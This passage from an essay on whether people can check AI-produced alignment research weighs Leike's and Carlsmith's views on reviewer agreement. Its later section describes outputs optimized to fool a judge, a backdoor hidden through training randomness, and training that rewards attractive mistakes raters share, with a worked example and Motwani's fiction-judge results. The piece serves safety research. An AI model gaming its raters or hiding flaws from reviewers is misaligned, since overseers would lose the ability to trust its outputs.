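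Explaining why he prefers research with measurable results, Leike similarly writes that the alignment research community "largely disagrees about whether any conceptual piece constitutes real progress". This complicates his argument from NeurIPS. If agreement among reviewers is evidence that AI systems can take over research while people check it, then disagreement about conceptual work should be evidence that AI systems can't easily take over conceptual work.

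Nobody seems to have measured this disagreement, so Leike's remark is an impression rather than an agreement rate. The disagreement may also reflect different priorities. Two researchers could agree that an argument is correct but disagree about whether it matters, just as two raters can agree that an answer is accurate but disagree about its length. An experiment like the one at NeurIPS could test this by sending the same conceptual papers to two panels and asking about correctness and importance separately.

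Leike also gives a reason not to be too pessimistic. If people couldn't evaluate safety research, somebody who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else, so research done entirely by humans would be in trouble too. Carlsmith accepts part of this but points out that we usually have some evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, because we know their history and motives. With an AI system we may have only the finished text, so the same text may deserve less trust.

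Carlsmith suggests starting with the research that people can evaluate. AI systems would first do a lot of experimental safety research, including experiments on how to help people judge difficult arguments and how to detect deception inside a model. Developers could then use the results to supervise conceptual research. He thinks getting that far probably doesn't require major conceptual advances, but he doesn't rule it out. If it does, people will have to evaluate at least some of those advances without this help.

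### Work that someone has optimized to please the judge

All these agreement rates come from work that people or models produced under particular conditions, and training changes those conditions. Leike warns that inputs designed to fool a judge may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He points out that Go programs stronger than any human still lose to simple tricks found by searching for them. He also notes that a developer can put a hidden weakness into a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know about the trick would see nothing wrong with the training code.

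Running code from an untrusted model to see what it does may be unsafe. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it, which would reverse the usual gap between doing a task and judging it.

Training can cause this problem even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it can reward mistakes that raters share. Suppose again that raters are right on 85% of ordinary pairs but only 10% of misleading ones. If 5% of pairs are misleading, the raters are right on 81% of all pairs and agree with each other on 75%. If training on their choices then teaches the model to produce attractive mistakes, until half the pairs are misleading, the raters are right less than half the time but agree on 78% of pairs. A developer who monitored only the agreement rate would think the labels had improved slightly.

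Motwani and colleagues observed a milder version when they trained a small model to write fiction. With a fixed list of criteria, the judge's scores rose steadily, but the stories showed no consistent improvement when compared with the original model's. When training rewarded only one criterion, such as a coherent plot, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality rose for about 100 steps and then declined.

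The problem may be manageable. Motwani and colleagues changed the target before the decline began by adding a new criterion every 100 steps and having the judge compare stories instead of scoring them separately. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time.

The NeurIPS papers were also written to please reviewers, so the conference is slightly better evidence for Leike than an experiment with random documents would be. But an author sees a handful of reviews a year and has a reputation to protect, whereas a model like InstructGPT gets hundreds of thousands of scores from a reward model during training. An agreement rate measured at the start of training is therefore weak evidence about how well people will judge the model's later outputs. Developers could get better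 evidence by periodically planting known flaws in the model's newest answers during training and checking whether raters still find them as often as they did at the start.
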